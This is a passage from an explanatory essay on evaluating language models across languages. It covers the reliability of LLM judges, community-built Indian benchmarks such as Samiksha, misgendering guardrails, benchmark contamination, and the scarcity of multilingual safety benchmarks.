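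This has limits, however. Some of the models were easy to rank, with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B at or near the bottom in every language. Judging more answers doesn't cancel out a model's preference for its own. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for the start-up to use. That requires direct assessment, where GPT-4 was weakest.

The rankings are also based on very few questions. Each model wrote only 20 answers in Hindi, which were reused across comparisons, so one unusually bad answer could make a model lose 19 of them. The 90,000 human judgments are a good measure of what people thought of those answers, but a much poorer measure of how a model would do on other questions. The results on culture depend on just ten questions per language.

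Watts and his co-authors wanted more questions but could not easily add them. Each extra question in Hindi would require 190 more comparisons, or nearly 48 hours of work in total if three raters each spent about five minutes on every comparison. Pay may not have been the main obstacle. Karya's workers earned 10 rupees per item, and if each of the three raters received that much, all the ratings together cost about 910,000 rupees, or around $11,000 at the time, before overheads.

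Sitaram said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the goal was to have LLMs do the evaluation they do well and leave the rest to people, whom she called "the ultimate authority on the evaluation". Watts and colleagues also concluded that multilingual evaluation needs both LLMs and people.

This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which answers go to people. In METAL, the models' scores were closest to the human scores where all three raters agreed, and nobody can know where raters will agree before asking them. Human raters can also be wrong, as the Hindi summary about the president shows.

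### Newer judges

Other researchers have since tested stronger models, and the results depend heavily on what the judge has to do. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same material in 25 languages and checked whether their verdicts stayed the same. They mostly did not, with an average kappa of about 0.3. But every answer in this study was correct, so the data were again lopsided, which can make kappa low even when most verdicts agree. GPT-3.5 rightly accepted 98% of the answers on one test and still had a kappa of only 0.14.

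*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) fixed this by using one right and one wrong answer to each question. GPT-6.1 gave nearly the same verdicts in all 23 languages, with a kappa of 0.95. Its accuracy was 93% in Yoruba and 97% in English. The two kappas aren't comparable, so some of the rise may not be progress. Still, the best judges now have only a small language gap on questions with a right answer. Smaller models have a larger gap, as they did in MEGAVERSE. In the 2026 paper, Qwen3.8-27B scored 69% in Yoruba and 90% in English.

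When GPT-6.1 compared the quality of two answers, across 47 language varieties, it picked the one that people had rated higher 72% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The correlation between its scores for single answers and human scores was only 0.30. Low-resource languages can't fully explain the disagreement, because the model did slightly better on comparisons in Swahili (75%) than in American English (70%). People's tastes probably differ too much for any judge to match them closely.

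In other tests, the language clearly matters. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' scores generally correlated better with human scores in English, French and German than in four South Asian languages. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Hindi and 0.67 in Telugu. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 rate METAL's summaries. On a version of F1 that counts every score level equally, it scored 65 out of 100 in English, 58 in Swahili, 38 in Hindi and 33 in Bengali. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, but Bengali again scored lowest.

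The generous scoring that Hada and his co-authors noticed in 2023 has also appeared in newer models. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had model evaluators score identical content in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, and slightly larger with GPT-4.1-mini.

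Comparing two answers in the same language hides this bias, because the bias raises both scores equally. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did better at comparisons in Pariksha. The bias causes problems when a company sets one pass mark for all languages. In a safety test, one evaluator in the study accepted 23% of English responses but 67% of Ukrainian ones, although it was good at picking the better of two responses in both languages.

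Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found in *MM-EVAL* that evaluators gave good texts lower scores and bad texts higher ones in low-resource languages, which makes them worse at telling good from bad. Lowering all the scores in a language, or setting a stricter pass mark, would not necessarily solve the problem, because more of the good texts would be rejected as well.

Liu and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Their results give some evidence on whether Sitaram's division of labour can work. In principle, a company could keep the verdicts Jev is confident about and send the rest to people. When checking right and wrong answers, Jev was at least 90% confident in 47% of cases, and 98% of those verdicts were correct. When rating quality, it was that confident in only 4% of cases, and just 63% of those ratings matched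 the human ones. People would therefore still have to rate quality in nearly all cases, which is where a cheap judge would help most.

Doğruöz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. Eight of the papers did not compare the judge with any human ratings or known answers, and three of those eight used it to judge text in low-resource languages. Another team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it only in English.

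## 2025 and 2026: benchmarks built with communities, and safety testing beyond English

Pariksha also included a safety test. Watts and colleagues gave the models Hindi prompts designed to elicit toxic text, had GPT-4 decide whether the completions were toxic, and searched them for words on a Hindi block list. For ethical reasons, they did not ask Karya's workers to read this material, so no human rater checked the results.

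GPT-3.5-Turbo did best, producing toxic completions for about 10% of the prompts, while Google's Gemma and the models built on it did worst. This ranking is hard to trust. The block list contained mostly the basic forms of words, so it missed several toxic completions that used other forms. GPT-4 was partly judging related models, and Sitaram's earlier studies of LLM judges had included too little offensive text to show whether GPT-4 would detect it. The commercial services also blocked prompts before the model could answer, so the test compared filtered products with unfiltered models.

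Sparing the workers was reasonable, but it meant that the most sensitive part of the evaluation relied on GPT-4, the least trusted method. Trained raters who agreed to the task could at least have read a small sample to measure how often GPT-4 was wrong.

### Misgendering in 42 languages and dialects

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) studied misgendering, which means referring to someone by a gender that does not match their identity. People can judge this harm without reading abuse. A model may misgender a doctor, for example, when it summarises a meeting and has to choose a pronoun although nobody has mentioned the doctor's gender.

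English speakers can easily avoid specifying gender by using "they", but many languages have no equivalent. Russian speakers told the team that using a plural pronoun for one person sounds very unnatural. In Spanish, a group of ten women and one man is grammatically masculine. Some German writers put an asterisk inside a noun to include everyone, but the main body that regulates German spelling has not accepted this. Turkish grammar makes no gender distinctions, so its speakers hardly need a workaround.

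The team therefore wrote a separate guardrail, or set of instructions to add to the model's prompt, for each language. They started from Microsoft's style guides and asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with the advice from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English and 3.4 for Hebrew. The team then revised the advice. The German guardrail now tells the model to prefer neutral words such as *Team* and allows the asterisk only if the user has already used it.

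The test of the guardrails used transcripts of 20 invented meetings in each language, which GPT-4o wrote and native speakers corrected. GPT-4o then summarised every transcript twice, once with the guardrail and once without any instruction about gender. Three native speakers per language rated the summaries in 27 of the languages.

The share of summaries that assumed a gender without evidence fell from 70% to 24%. The share that gave someone the wrong gender fell less, from 26% to 14%, and it fell in only 54% of the languages. The summaries' quality rose slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2.

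In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the human raters found slightly more wrong genders with the guardrail than without it. GPT-4o also rated the summaries, and its ratings showed an improvement in all four languages. Its agreement with the human majority on this measure was low, with a kappa of 0.14. A company that relied on GPT-4o alone would have introduced the guardrail in these languages without noticing the problem.

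The drop in gender assumptions is large enough to matter, but the study can't show how much of it came from consulting native speakers. The team did not test a single general instruction not to assume anyone's gender, which might have achieved much of the effect. Only 2% of the participants identified as non-binary, so few of the people most exposed to misgendering helped write the advice.

Still, ten people and a page of instructions per language cost far less than a new dataset. It is unclear whether this works for low-resource languages. A Microsoft application already supported all 42 languages and dialects. They include no Indian languages and no Bantu languages, some of which have up to 18 noun classes.

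### Samiksha: from interviews to questions

A guardrail can only address a harm that somebody has already identified. Samiksha, a benchmark for Indian languages, starts by asking people who work with communities what users need. Its name is a Sanskrit-derived word for careful analysis. Microsoft Research India built it with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to involve the public in evaluating and governing AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* makes the political case, warning that countries may deploy AI at scale without the means to evaluate it themselves.

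*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a health pilot from the summer of 2025. The researchers first interviewed five civil society groups, four of which already ran chatbots. The groups described what people ask and what a good answer looks like, and the researchers sorted the topics into eight themes, including maternal health and care for older people.

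Karya then recruited five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, who wrote 810 questions on these themes. One Hindi speaker wrote that the older women at home say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but doctors at the hospital prevent this, and asked what the family should do. Translated medical exams rarely contain questions like this, where a useful answer has to address the older women's advice and the hospital's practice as well as the medicine.

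However, the workers had to imagine what they would ask, and their questions tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice. The researchers' examples also influenced the questions, and one example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. The team had the workers translate 260 questions from the logs of a working chatbot as well, but left these out of the evaluation, partly because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

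Real messages can be much messier. Sitaram's 2025 keynote at a workshop of the AI conference NeurIPS, *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, drew on an earlier project with a chatbot for cataract patients in Bengaluru. Sitaram quoted a patient who asked how long "saving" should not be done after surgery, presumably meaning shaving.

In the last step of the pilot, 23 native speakers rated answers from Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M. They scored each answer for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy, and chose between pairs of answers. Hamna and colleagues wrote no reference answers, because many of the questions have no single right answer and experts' time is scarce. Their design included ratings by experts, but the published ratings come from Karya's workers and two LLM judges.

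The two judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, gave nearly everything top marks, as GPT-4 had in 2023. Their scores correlated at about 0.13 with the human scores and 0.40 with each other. The workers said that accuracy was hard to assess, so the judges may have been right about some of the answers they scored higher than the workers did.

### Version 1 and the trouble with GPT-5

In her keynote, Sitaram announced a much larger version with six subject areas, about 30 models and a leaderboard in February 2026. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, presents version 1, which covers four areas (health, law, education and finance) and 17 models. The benchmark has 23,785 questions in ten Indian languages and Indian English, based on interviews with 14 civil society groups. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of 14 of the models. The report includes the leaderboards. It is undated but cites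 a page accessed on 13 February 2026.

The team replaced the question about accuracy with one about trust: would the rater trust the answer completely, only after checking it, or not without an expert? They also asked whether the answer showed an understanding of the rater's local context. Each answer received an overall score from 1 to 3:

*score = (content + language + trust + local knowledge) / 4*

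For content and language, an answer got 3 if the rater found no problems, 2 for one problem, and 1 for two or more.

Human evaluators ranked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 first, with a score of 2.68, and OpenAI's GPT-5 last, about 0.25 points lower. The four LLM judges ranked GPT-5 first. Kendall's tau between the human and LLM rankings was 0.27 across all models, so the two rankings put about 64% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. They agreed much less than the rankings in Pariksha had, perhaps because this time the team dropped the models with unusable answers before the human evaluation.

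Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the judges favour the way GPT-5 writes. They may be right, but GPT-5's rank among human raters also depended on the method. It came last when they scored each answer alone, but second of the 14 models, just behind Gemma 3, when they compared two answers side by side. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because it counts length as a problem when an answer is scored alone, and GPT-5's answers were often long and full of jargon. In a comparison, a long answer can still be better than a short one that leaves out what the user needs. So GPT-5's last place is weak evidence that Indian users would dislike it.

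High scores can also be misleading. The 14 models averaged 2.57 out of 3, but when people compared two answers, they called both bad 24% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time. In Tamil, they called both bad 39% of the time.

The examples of poor answers are more useful to a developer than the ranking. When asked in Bengali whether it is safe to pay an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment services used in Bangladesh rather than India. The mistake is understandable because the prompt didn't include the user's location, but the answer didn't help an Indian user. A Gujarati answer contained literal translations of English phrases such as "stepping stone".

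Eleven experts from six civil society groups also discussed a small set of answers on health, education and finance, mainly in English. The health experts warned that when a problem is urgent, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home treatment alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who fear a diagnosis may then delay getting care. The workers' rating form has no question about danger, so such an answer could easily go unnoticed. The form also doesn't establish whether an answer is correct, since people may trust a persuasive answer that is medically wrong. Version 1 is a good test of whether answers are clear and suited to India, but not of whether they are safe to follow.

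The team improved one LLM judge, Sarvam-M, by giving it examples of human ratings in the same language and subject. Its agreement with the human ranking, measured by tau, rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. Examples had not helped GPT-4 in the 2023 study, perhaps because those examples matched the answers less closely. The gain may be smaller on new questions because the examples came from the same human ratings that the team used to measure agreement.

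### Should a good benchmark stay private?

Sitaram advised researchers to build a separate benchmark for each language and culture, to involve its intended users, and to avoid recycling web data or older benchmarks. She also repeated her earlier warnings about LLM judges. Her most debatable advice was to avoid releasing a benchmark if its results will inform important decisions.

Uppadhyay and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research India that includes Sitaram, tested seven recent models for contamination on nine benchmarks. They wrote nine paraphrases of each item and checked whether a model did significantly better on the original wording, which would suggest that it had memorised the item. On PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same, they flagged 67.9% of the combinations of model and language. On MILU, a newer benchmark for Indian languages, they flagged none.

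Both figures have caveats. PAWS-X depends on small differences in wording, so a paraphrase may change how hard an item is. At the team's threshold, the method could flag up to about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so a result of zero may partly mean that it misses cases. On the translation benchmark FLORES, earlier methods had flagged all seven models tested, while this one flagged 1.2% of combinations.

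MILU is also public. The team concludes that a benchmark's age and prominence predict contamination, which supports replacing test items regularly as much as hiding them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find faulty questions in a private benchmark or check a disputed result such as GPT-5's. They have to trust whoever holds the benchmark, and Microsoft helped build Samiksha, which ranked Microsoft's own model, Phi-4, against competitors. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. To prevent leaks, Bhat and colleagues tested mostly open models, which they could run themselves. The only closed model they tested was GPT-5, which they reached through Microsoft's cloud service, so version 1 has no results for Claude or Gemini.

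A reasonable compromise would be to publish a representative sample of the current questions with all the human ratings, and release the rest only once new questions have replaced them. When a state government is choosing which health chatbot to buy, for example, an independent body should hold the unreleased questions.

### Who tests safety in which language?

Sitaram's keynote also argued for testing safety beyond English. She cited research from 2024 that found more toxic output in low-resource languages, and stereotypes that models carried from one language into another. Safeguards also tend to be weaker in low-resource languages. An English safety test would miss these problems, and a translated one has the limits that the 2023 fairness survey described. The studies she cited used older models, so they don't measure how large the difference is now. Newer results would have to come from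 safety benchmarks in these languages, and very few exist.

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset as one entry, and 56% of the entries were translations from English. More than a third of the languages appeared in only one benchmark. The sample is small, since *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) covers over 2,000 non-English benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 alone. A different selection of benchmarks would change the percentages.

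The audit puts the number of entries on safety and toxicity at roughly 25. This appears to be a mistake, because its own breakdown by language class implies about 100:

| Class of language | All entries | Share on safety | Implied safety entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Winners) | 359 | 7% | 25 |
| 4 (Underdogs) | 427 | 9% | 38 |
| 3 (Rising Stars) | 470 | 4% | 19 |
| 2 (Hopefuls) | 344 | 3% | 10 |
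| 1 (Scraping-Bys) | 638 | 1% | 6 |
| 0 (Left-Behinds) | 177 | 1% | 2 |

The correction hardly affects the main point. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 have about 18 safety entries between them, so most have none.

Developers publish little to fill this gap. Of the 23 model releases the team examined, only four reported multilingual safety results: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya. The others tested safety only in English or did not report it at all. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, but a hospital in Kerala choosing a chatbot can't use those. The audit dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

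Governments have started to ask for broader evaluation. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments included one on "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The Samiksha team had been involved in the preparations through an official pre-summit event, Karya, Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India's *Samiksha Roundtable on Building Evaluation Frameworks for a Safer and Inclusive AI* (2025). According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, the commitment calls for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". That wording doesn't mention safety, so a company could publish accuracy scores in a dozen languages and claim to have met the commitment while testing for toxic output only in English.
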